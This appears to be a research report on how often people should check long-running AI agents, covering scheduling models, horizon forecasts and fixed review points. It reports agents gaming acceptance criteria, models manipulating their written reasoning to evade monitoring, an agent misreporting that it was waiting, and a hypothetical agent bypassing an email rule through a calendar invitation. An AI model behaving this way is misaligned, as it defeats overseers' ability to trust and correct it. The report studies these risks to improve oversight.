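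Some tasks have no clear stages at the start. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives the example of "modernize this service", which could mean almost anything until somebody decides what must stay the same and what counts as finished. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, say that when uncertainty is high, people should step in as problems come up instead of at preset checkpoints.

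But the first milestone can be a finding, reached within a fixed budget. When the Salesforce agent's training runs were too slow, the driver wrote six ranked hypotheses, each with a prediction, and a worker tested them under new instructions every half hour. The time per step fell from 958 seconds to 180. A person could review hypotheses in the same way and then set the next milestone. Strict stopping rules can cut off good ideas, because early tests can mislead. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped their most ambitious ideas within hours on weak evidence.

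Summaries can leave out the evidence a reviewer needs. The Salesforce driver reads at most 40 lines of any log, and the person is even further removed from the raw results. The system partly compensates by citing a source file for every number and sending upwards the full text of any escalation or decision to abandon an experiment. A reviewer can then check the sources for a few important claims, but this won't reveal a problem that no summary mentions.

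Asking for evidence in advance helps too. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared ordinary requests with contracts that set out the limits, the acceptance criteria and the evidence to return. With contracts, the share of reports that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%, and AI reviewers rated the evidence higher in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lower in none. Every run passed the hidden tests with or without a contract, so the work itself was no better, and the contracts increased running time by 38%. The tasks were small, and human reviewers might have judged the reports differently.

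An agent can also satisfy a criterion without doing the work. One of the Salesforce reviewers found such a shortcut in a planned set of training tasks, and the team's system rebuilt the set before using it. Hiding the exact tests makes shortcuts harder, but agents also fail when they don't know what the task requires. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an agent installing a database program did much of the work but missed one condition for success. A second system completed the job by listing the conditions explicitly and checking them in parts. A sensible compromise is to tell the agent every requirement but keep the test cases secret. Where the agent writes the tests, a reviewer can deliberately break the code, as Schmalbach did, to see whether the tests fail.

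The number of milestones also grows with the task if their size stays the same. Dividing the code that Sumner's agents translated for Bun into 570-line milestones would have produced about 940 of them, or 85 a day. Sumner used a three-file trial to check the procedure once before agents repeated it more than a thousand times. This works when most of the task is repetition. For other tasks, a person can review a few large milestones and leave the smaller ones inside them to AI models. This keeps the number of human reviews manageable, but each review covers more work that the person knows only from summaries.

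## How often should a person check a long task?

A person should check a long task often enough that the time spent checking is worth about as much as the work they expect to lose between checks. As agents become more reliable, the gap between checks should widen, but more slowly than time horizons grow. A horizon four times as long justifies a gap only about twice as long. This result comes from a simplified model, and the main experiment on when to check used tasks of about four minutes.

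### An experiment with scheduled checks

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on jobs such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When the final result was wrong, most people went through the record from the beginning until they found the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking everything didn't appeal either, and one participant said they would rather do the job themselves.

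The researchers turned this into a scheduling problem. After each step, the software either lets the agent continue or asks the person to confirm the work so far. Each step has its own chance of success, and once one step goes wrong, all later steps count as wrong too. For every possible next check, the model adds up:

- the time the person needs to confirm the result;
- if the result is wrong, the time to inspect each step up to the first error and to redo the work from there;
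- the expected time for the rest of the task, with the best choice of later checks.

The calculation works backwards from the last step and, for each position, picks the next check that minimizes the time to finish. In a simulated 16-step task, it schedules a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end if it gets 99% right. When four steps in the middle are less reliable than the rest, the checks cluster around them. Among simulated schedules with randomly placed checks, the best were only slightly slower than the calculated one, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

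In the main experiment, 48 people monitored a simulated agent on three kinds of task: online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each kind twice, once with scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

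The time saved in ordinary use is probably less than 13.5%. Every compared trial contained an error, but at the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The agent was also running for 78% of the measured time. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would gain less from a shorter wait and lose more from each interruption.

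The finding about early errors is more likely to hold for long tasks, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In the experiment, each confirmation was also 38% quicker with scheduled checks, since people had to consider only the most recent steps.

### What an agent's question is worth

An agent can also bring a person back into the work by asking a question. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such questions help. They took tasks that agents could already do at least partly and deleted information from the instructions, such as which data to use. The agents could ask questions of an AI model that played the user and had the original instructions.

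On 100 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% without asking questions and on 78% with questions. It had solved all of the original tasks, so asking recovered more than half of the loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs, compared with 73% for Sonnet, and asked more questions per run.

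To see how agents respond to the burden of interrupting someone, the researchers varied their description of the user. The table shows the results over 300 runs with Sonnet. Gain is the increase in the share of intermediate goals Sonnet reached.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
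| Very busy, not to be disturbed over details | 124 | 16.7 points |

With the busy user, Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions and kept about two-thirds of the gain. The other 142 questions added about half as much each as the first 124. Pu and colleagues don't estimate the burden of answering a question, so their results can't show which of these policies is best. If each question took a person five minutes, the additional 142 would take about 12 hours and recover the equivalent of about 27 complete tasks. They would then be worth asking if repairing a failed task takes more than about half an hour.

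A simulated user answers immediately and knows the answer, so questions to a real person would take longer and sometimes help less. The models are also several generations old. With newer models, each additional question will probably still help less than the one before, because an agent with a limited number of questions can ask the most important ones first.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying the goal of a task loses nearly all its value once the agent is 10% of the way through. Clarifying the inputs, such as which file to use, stays useful until about halfway. After that, asking for any clarification gave worse results than never asking. In 300 unscripted sessions, none of the leading models tested asked at the best time. Some asked too much, and others never asked. A person who wants to confirm the goal therefore shouldn't wait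 for the agent to raise it.

### A formula for the gap between checks

The experiments don't give a rule for tasks that last hours or days. The following model is this report's own and is deliberately simple. It adds up the costs of checking and of not checking, in hours of the person's time, for each hour of human-equivalent work that the agent does:

cost per hour = a/T + b + λvT/2

T is the gap between checks. The other symbols are:

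- a, the fixed cost of a check, such as stopping other work and remembering what the agent was doing;
- b, the time it takes to read the agent's work, per hour of work;
- λ, the number of serious errors the agent makes per hour of work;
- v, the cost of each hour that the agent goes on working after an error.

The last term comes from the average detection delay. The agent makes λT errors on average between two checks. An error is equally likely at any point in the gap, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average. The expected loss is therefore λT × T/2 × v per gap, or λvT/2 per hour.

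A longer gap spreads the fixed cost over more work but lets errors run for longer. The total is lowest when those two costs are equal, which gives:

T = √(2a/(λv))

An agent's failure rate, λ, can be calculated from its time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate fits METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. On that assumption, the 50% horizon is a half-life, so λ is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the horizon.

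Suppose that a is a quarter of an hour and v is 1, so that an hour of lost work costs as much as an hour of the person's time. The formula then gives:

| 50% horizon | Best gap between checks | Checks per 8 hours of work | Checks in a task as long as the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.7 hours | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 64 hours | 6.8 hours | 1.2 | 9.4 |

The number of checks per hour of work falls with the square root of the horizon, so it halves each time the horizon quadruples. But if people also give the agent tasks that are four times as long, the number of checks per task doubles. Whether supervision seems to become more or less frequent therefore depends on whether checks are counted per task or per hour.

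The gaps between checks are measured by how long the work would take a person. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish 3.4 hours of work in about half an hour, so its supervisor would have to check that often. If the next model has the same horizon but runs twice as fast, the supervisor would have to check every 15 minutes.

The result isn't very sensitive to the inputs. Because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four makes the gap wrong by a factor of two, and a gap twice or half as long as the best one raises the sum of the first and last terms by only 25%. A rough guess at the error rate is good enough, as long as it comes from similar work. OpenAI's research tasks had an equivalent horizon of a little over two hours in October, far below the benchmark figures. That horizon would mean a check about every 1.2 hours.

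Computer engineers have long used a similar square-root rule to decide how often a machine should save its work in case it crashes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AI agents in which a failed check means redoing all the work since the last check, not just the part after the error. Errors therefore waste more work, so the gaps between checks are shorter. With the table's inputs, the gap is 1.1 hours for a four-hour horizon and 2.3 hours for a 16-hour one, still about a doubling.

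They tested their law on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where it made an error in about 5% of steps. When a check cost as much as one, four or 16 model calls, the cheapest gap between checks, of those they tried, was four, eight or 16 steps respectively, as the law predicted. The checker was a program that never made a mistake, and the steps were all alike. The test supports the law's arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the law works when the checker is a person.

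### Reading time sets a floor

The reading cost b doesn't appear in the formula for T, because the person reads the same amount of work whether in many short checks or a few long ones. Better agents reduce the other costs but not this one.

Suppose reading takes six minutes for each hour of the agent's work. With a four-hour horizon, the fixed time needed for each check adds about nine minutes per hour of work, for a total of 15. With a 64-hour horizon, it adds about two minutes, for a total of eight. Making the horizon 16 times as long therefore reduces the supervisor's workload by only a little under half, and an even longer horizon could not bring it below the six minutes spent reading.

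At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a person who only reviewed agents' work would have about 19 minutes for each hour that an agent runs. If the agent does five hours of human-equivalent work in that hour, and each of those five hours takes six minutes to read, reading it all would take 30 minutes. The reviewer couldn't keep up, even by checking less often.

The floor would be lower if the person read only part of the work or a summary, but the check would be more likely to miss an error.

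If a check took only the time needed to read the work, with no fixed time added, there would be no reason to wait between checks. Zhao and colleagues get the same result from their law, in which the best schedule checks every step when the effort of a check is purely proportional to the work it covers. Software that helps a person pick up where they left off more quickly would therefore allow more frequent checks for the same total effort.

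### When checks miss errors

The formula assumes that each check finds every error. If a check has a catch rate of q, and every check has the same chance of finding an error that earlier ones missed, the person needs 1/q checks on average to find it. The first comes after half a gap on average, and each later one takes a full gap more. The average detection delay is therefore:

T(1/q − 1/2)

If checks catch every error, an error goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, where T is the gap between checks. If they catch 80% of errors, the delay is 1.5 times as long. If they catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it is about 14 times as long. At that rate, with a gap of 1.7 hours, the average error would go unnoticed for nearly 12 hours of work, compared with 51 minutes if checks were perfect.

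The person could compensate by checking more often. At a 13.6% catch rate and a four-hour horizon, the best gap between checks shrinks from 1.7 hours to about 28 minutes. But the checks and lost work would then take up about 1.1 hours for every hour of work, not counting reading time, so the person would be better off doing the job by hand.

The catch rate is probably higher than 13.6% when people review an hour or two of work at a scheduled time, because those testers were answering prompts while trying to do something else. Nobody seems to have measured the catch rate for scheduled reviews of long tasks, though it matters as much as the error rate. Raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 27% would cut the delay by more than half without adding any checks.

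The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily and that people can repair it. Where harm can become permanent, the time left to stop it limits the gap between checks, whatever interval the formula gives.

### Where the model fails

The least certain assumption is that an agent makes errors at a constant rate. Ord withdrew it in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. For every model, the failure rate seemed to fall as the task went on. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, Hamilton's typical curve implies a 16% chance of failure in the first 1.6 hours, compared with about 7% at a constant rate. If that is right, people should check more often near the start and less often later.

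But a falling curve can also appear when no agent's failure rate falls. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks it is still getting right at greater lengths are mostly easy, and the average failure rate seems to drop. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proves that a success curve like METR's, unless it is unusually steep, is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

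Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than that, the failure rate rises during the task. Zhao found this pattern for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for tasks on which people had been timed.

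Even the stronger result may have arisen because difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't show whether this is the explanation. It's therefore unclear whether later checks should be closer together or further apart. The case for an early check holds either way, because early errors waste the most work and questions about the goal soon lose their value.

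The error rate also depends on the kind of work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined more than 10,000 agent runs and found that success fell roughly geometrically as tasks got longer, as a constant error rate would predict, but faster for some kinds of task than for others. It fell fastest when one wrong edit made all the later steps wrong. The kind of task seemed to matter almost as much as the model. A supervisor who used a single horizon for every task would check some too often and others too rarely.

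The catch-rate calculation assumes checks are independent, but a person who misses an error once is likely to miss it again for the same reason, so the real delay is probably longer than calculated. It also assumes the catch rate stays the same however often the person checks, which is unlikely because of approval fatigue.

The formula also becomes inaccurate when the gap between checks is long compared with the average time between errors. It treats errors as rare, so it can count the same lost hour twice and ignores the chance that the agent will fail again when it redoes the work. In the simulated 16-step task from *When Should Users Check?*, checking and redoing a step each took 10 seconds. With 99% accuracy per step, the formula gives a gap of about 14 steps, which in practice means one check at the end, the same result as the full calculation. With 70% accuracy, the formula gives a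 check every two or three steps, whereas the full calculation gives one after nearly every step.

The same problem appears when lost work matters little to the person. If they aren't waiting for the agent, an hour of its wasted work may set them back only a tenth of an hour. With a four-hour horizon, the formula then gives a gap of 5.4 hours, by which time the agent has probably made an error. Counting each lost hour only once lengthens the gap to about 8.5 hours. Also spreading the burden of checks and lost work over only the work that survives shortens it to about 4.7 hours. When each wasted hour sets the person back a full hour (v = 1), the same two corrections give 1.9 and 1.6 hours instead of 1.7, so the choice makes little difference when lost work matters enough to justify frequent checks.

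## Will human checks keep becoming rarer?

People will probably give less and less attention to each hour of work their agents do, because the agents' output is growing much faster than the number of people who can read it. They may also check each task less often, but that is less certain. Forecasters mostly predict what agents will be able to do, and few have published predictions about how people will supervise the work.

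### Three forecasts in one

A prediction that checks will become rarer usually combines three forecasts:

- Longer horizons: agents will complete tasks that take people longer.
- Longer unsupervised runs: agents will work for longer before anyone looks at the result.
- Less attention per unit of work: people will spend fewer minutes checking each hour of human-equivalent work.

The task horizon can lengthen, runs can take more time, and human attention can fall, each without the others. If the horizon becomes eight times as long and the model eight times as fast, a run takes the same time as before. An agent can run all night, and its owner can then spend the whole morning reading what it did. Someone can also start 16 agents on ten-minute jobs and read none of the results, so attention falls even though neither the tasks nor the runs are long.

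### One year at the recent pace

If the horizon doubles every four months, it becomes eight times as long in a year. At that rate, METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for a model it tested in March 2026 would grow to at least 128 hours by March 2027, a little over three working weeks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* extends the same trend and suggests that agents could manage tasks of about that length in 2027. Kwa and colleagues extended the slower trend they saw in 2025 and projected a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

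How longer tasks affect checks depends on the rule people follow. Suppose someone checks a 16-hour task four times, and a year later gives an agent a 128-hour task. The table shows arithmetic for this invented example, not a prediction.

| Rule | Checks per task | Checks per 8 hours of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 2 |
| Same number of checks per task | 4 | 0.25 |
| Same interval between checks | 32 | 2 |
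| Interval grows with the square root of the horizon | about 11 | about 0.7 |

If tasks become eight times as long and the number of checks per task stays fixed, the density of checks falls to one eighth. Keeping the interval between checks fixed preserves the density but requires eight times as many checks per task. Under the square-root rule, which balances the effort of checking against the work lost, each task gets about 2.8 times as many checks and density falls by the same factor.

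At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would grow only 3.6-fold in a year, and the square-root rule would change both figures by a factor of 1.9. The choice of rule therefore matters at least as much as how fast the horizon grows.

The example also assumes that people delegate tasks as long as the 50% horizon, which agents fail half the time. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Eightfold growth would raise these to about two hours and a little over one hour, though he argues that growth is slower on real work than on benchmarks. Someone who delegated only tasks that agents usually complete would still get results back several times a day.

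### The cost of waiting for a person

An agent produces nothing while it waits for a person, and the loss grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent needs an answer after every hour of running, and each answer takes the person five minutes. Four agents would take up about 20 minutes of each hour. With 16 agents, the person could give at most 12 answers an hour, so about four agents would be idle at any time even if the person did nothing else. The person would then have to run fewer agents, answer faster or have the agents stop less often, and only the last option leaves room for many more agents.

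LinearB, which measures software teams' productivity, analysed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. Agents' code changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, according to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. The delay gives managers a reason to drop the review, but it also suggests that many hadn't dropped it yet. Some changes may have waited only because nobody was responsible for them, which LinearB considers a central problem and sells a product to solve.

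Amazon Web Services has gone further with an open-source project called Kiro Crew. Inside IT's *Dirigenten gesucht* reports that three full-time developers and their agents merged 1,000 changes in a week. Reviewing every change themselves would have left the developers about seven minutes for each. Instead, every change goes through automatic tests and several AI reviewers, which run on different models so that they don't all miss the same things. The system merges simple changes itself, and a person decides on the rest.

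Human checks will probably become rarer fastest in work where a program can tell whether the result is right. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing very large software jobs of this kind with only moderately sophisticated supporting software. A person who can trust the tests loses little by skipping the intermediate checks. We can't assume the same for work whose quality only a person can judge.

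Product defaults are also making human checks rarer. Anthropic's auto mode already removes most approval prompts for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and most users won't change a default that saves them time.

### What the laboratories are building towards

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its September report describes a system that can work "under human supervision", while Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes one that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Both descriptions could be accurate if people stop supervising individual experiments and judge only the results, but that would still be a large reduction in checking.

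In June, Anthropic set out three scenarios:

- Progress stalls and today's capabilities spread through the economy. Anthropic doesn't think this is likely.
- AI does much of the work of AI development, while people set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks this is where things are probably heading.
- AI systems design and build their own successors, and people move most of their effort to oversight and verification. Anthropic calls this plausible if current trends continue.

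In Anthropic's second scenario, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic doesn't calculate how much time this would leave for checking, but at the lower figure, each person would be responsible for 100 times as much work. If they spent the whole day checking, they would have 36 seconds for each hour of human-equivalent work, and less than four seconds at the higher figure. They could still examine a few decisions closely, but they couldn't read most of the work.

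Anthropic expects this to cause problems. It says human code review has already become a bottleneck, and it has added an AI reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is an improvement, because all of those bugs had passed the checks Anthropic used at the time, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

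Anthropic also reports that, for a year, its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended work. Claude's success rate on those tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Another instance of Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, so the rate may be too high because of errors that users missed.

### Predictions about oversight itself

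The best-known forecasts are about AI capability. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point and still want its engineers to review code, so we can infer little from the date about how often humans will check AI work.

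Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has come closest to a forecast about oversight. Kahn reports that he expects "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". One of the main ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes as it works. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because the newest models can manipulate that text or complete complex tasks without it. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. If he is right, weak monitoring could limit unsupervised work even when the models are capable of it.

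In IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at HackerOne, predicts that agents will move too fast for a "human in the loop" to govern them. She wants people to oversee the safeguards instead. HackerOne is a security company, so her view is hardly neutral, but it matches what Amazon's developers already do.

Other authors predict that checks will get worse, whether or not they get rarer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues, much as Mitchell and colleagues do, that people lose the skill to supervise as they hand over more work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can properly review, and warns that this can happen unnoticed, long before anything fails. A company past that point might still report as many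 reviews as before.

### Will horizons keep growing this fast?

The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May expected slower growth. The median expert forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. For an 80% horizon of eight hours, the median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and 2037 among the public.

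These forecasts soon looked too cautious. Before the survey closed, METR had added a model at 3.1 hours, and at a four-month doubling time the horizon would pass eight hours within six months of that model's test. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast in January that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this much too conservative. She changed her mind because of a very noisy estimate of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

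In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He argues that letting models use more computing power to answer each question becomes extremely expensive, and that training by trial and reward mostly improves skills where a computer can verify success. He says METR's horizons might still keep rising for a while, because a benchmark that ignores cost can hide the expense.

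A reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, points out that better algorithms and hardware would still multiply effective computing power by about ten every 1.6 years. That is a good argument that progress will continue, but weaker evidence for a four-month doubling time, because the recent pace also depended on fast-growing spending.

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, found no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports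 that METR has no confidence in its conclusion about obstacles, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also heard that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, so progress can evidently speed up while people stay closely involved.

### Pauses and tighter controls

In the six months to September, most successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still needed at least one human intervention. According to Infobae, some researchers said in OpenAI's November report that agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

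The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI to restrict its agents for a time. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

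This is good evidence that a company will give up some speed after a serious failure, but weaker evidence that human checks will return. Much of the tightening consisted of secure environments and automatic monitoring. Work also moved to other models. In the week after 7 August, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, still rose by 62% between September and October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November.

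Documented contributions to OpenAI's safety and alignment work grew by 77% between January and September. According to TechRadar, OpenAI attributes this to hiring and to existing staff changing focus. Safety and alignment work includes research as well as supervision, so it's unclear how much of the increase went into checking agents.

Customers may have become more cautious too. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed some changes to live systems based only on automated evaluations, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month is probably partly due to differences between the two groups of respondents, and the figures combine plans with current practice. Even so, the drop is hard to reconcile with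 a steady move away from human approval.

### Evidence that would settle it

Each of the three forecasts needs its own test.

| Forecast | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer horizons | A 50% horizon near 128 hours by spring 2027, on tasks with measured human times | A doubling time of seven months or more |
| Longer unsupervised runs | Most successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI need no intervention | Most still need one, or companies restrict their agents again after new incidents |
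| Less attention per unit of work | Review minutes per human-equivalent hour keep falling | Review time grows as fast as agents' output |

A fall in interventions would be ambiguous by itself, so companies would also need to plant errors in the work and track the share that reviewers find. If review time fell and that share held steady, people would be supervising more efficiently. If both fell, they would be losing control of the work, even if the agents' success rates were still rising.

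## Should review points stay fixed as tasks grow longer?

A person should always review irreversible actions, however long the task is. Other review points can move as evidence about the agent builds up, provided someone limits how much time can pass before the work is read. Many companies and researchers already recommend something like this. They disagree mainly about whether the law should require particular checks.

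An agent's ability to complete longer tasks doesn't determine how closely a person supervises it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. It describes five roles for users: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A company could have users approve the actions of a very capable agent but only observe a weaker one that can do little harm.

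### Four meanings of "fixed"

A review point can be fixed in any of these ways:

- In time: someone checks after every 30 minutes of running time, or every morning.
- Per unit of work: someone checks after every four hours of human-equivalent work, or every 50 tool calls.
- At named milestones: someone judges each intermediate result before the next stage begins.
- By class of action: someone approves every payment, deletion or publication, whenever it comes up.

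No one seems to clearly advocate checking at fixed times, although some teams work that way. The person supervising Salesforce's ten-day project, for example, read its reports once a day. No one clearly advocates checking after a fixed amount of work either. Zhou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues come closest, but the intervals they calculate change with the agent's error rate. Peng and colleagues reject stops after an arbitrary number of tool calls.

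Milestones have more support. Peng and colleagues want an acceptance condition for every stage. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper about software built around agents, describes checkpoints that developers write into the specification before the software runs.

Checks tied to the type of action have the most support in industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares three companies' versions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user to confirm before it takes actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user actively supervises, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon Web Services lets developers require a confirmation or return control to the user, who can change the action's details. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or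 reject individual tool calls under a policy the developer sets.

### One agent under all four rules

Suppose a wholesaler's agent matches invoices to deliveries, corrects the ledger, draws up a payment list and then pays the suppliers. Today it handles 40 suppliers a month, which would take a bookkeeper 16 hours and takes the agent two. A year later it handles 320 suppliers a month, which would take a bookkeeper 128 hours and takes the agent, now running on a faster model, four. The numbers in the table are invented and chosen so that every rule starts with four checks.

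| Rule | Checks today | Checks a year later | Bookkeeper's work between checks a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes of running time | 4 | 8 | 16 hours |
| Every 4 hours of human-equivalent work | 4 | 32 | 4 hours |
| At the end of each of the four stages | 4 | 4 | 32 hours on average |
| Before any payment that is over £10,000 or goes to a changed bank account | 4 | 32 | no limit |

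The work-based rule keeps each check the same size, but the bookkeeper would have to do a check every seven and a half minutes for four hours. The milestone rule keeps the number of checks the same but makes each one eight times larger.

Suppose the agent applies the wrong tax rate while correcting the ledger, which would make it overpay every supplier slightly. The bookkeeper would have a chance to notice within 16 hours of work under the time-based rule and within four under the work-based rule. Under the milestone rule, the chance would come when the ledger is finished, which is later but still before any money has left. The rule about large payments would probably never reveal the error, because most of the payments are small and the amounts look normal.

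The result is the opposite when a forged email arrives during the payment stage and tells the agent that a supplier has changed banks. The rule about changed accounts stops the payment until the bookkeeper reviews it. Under the time-based and work-based rules, the money may have left before the next check. Under the milestone rule, the bookkeeper has already approved the payment list and learns of the change when the stage ends. Milestones and action classes therefore each catch errors that the other misses, provided the bookkeeper recognises the error.

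The list of classes can also be wrong. In the run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent renamed its own account and wrote to the wrong colleague. A rule for payments, deletions and publications would have covered neither action. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a hypothetical agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A rule about sending email would not cover that. It is therefore safer to define a class by its effect, such as "anything that reaches another person", than by the tool used.

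A milestone rule would have failed in Wang and colleagues' run too, because the agent never produced its first result. It spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting, so only a time limit would have alerted anyone.

### Arguments for fixed points

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people hand over to an agent, the more risk they face. They reviewed research and product descriptions and considered how rising autonomy affects 14 values. They conclude that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy, while for other values, such as efficiency, both benefits and risks can grow. They see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, and argue that developers should keep some human control even over systems that people hope could help with problems like climate change.

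Their proposal is narrower than the title suggests. They define "fully autonomous" systems as those that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their table of autonomy levels is looser and puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top. Claude Code would be fully autonomous according to the table. Under the stricter definition, an agent confined to a sandbox would be semi-autonomous, the kind they prefer. They rely on reasoning and examples, so they can't show how much a given check would reduce the risk.

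They don't recommend any frequency of review. They ask for reliable ways to override agents, clear boundaries on what agents may do, and ways to verify that agents stay within them. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. This example supports checking before an irreversible action more than checking on a regular schedule. It also relied on independent warning systems, which someone reading an agent's summary of its own work doesn't have.

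A fixed maximum interval between checks limits how long an error can go unnoticed, if the checks work. Under 1% of errors survive three independent checks that each catch 80%, but about 64% survive three that are as weak as the approvals of Anthropic's testers. A fixed schedule of poor checks therefore gives little protection, but without a maximum interval, errors could go unnoticed indefinitely.

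The incidents of 2026 support having some limit. OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case and Anthropic's in its earliest incident both lasted more than seven weeks. A weekly search of all contact with outside systems could have cut each delay to about a week.

Fixed points can also make responsibility clearer. Sun and colleagues write that "responsibility does not disappear with delegation". According to the Singapore report, the three companies' systems resume only after an explicit decision, which is recorded to show who allowed what. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they could judge the request. Otherwise, the blame shifts from the company that designed an unreadable prompt to the employee who pressed "yes" on it.

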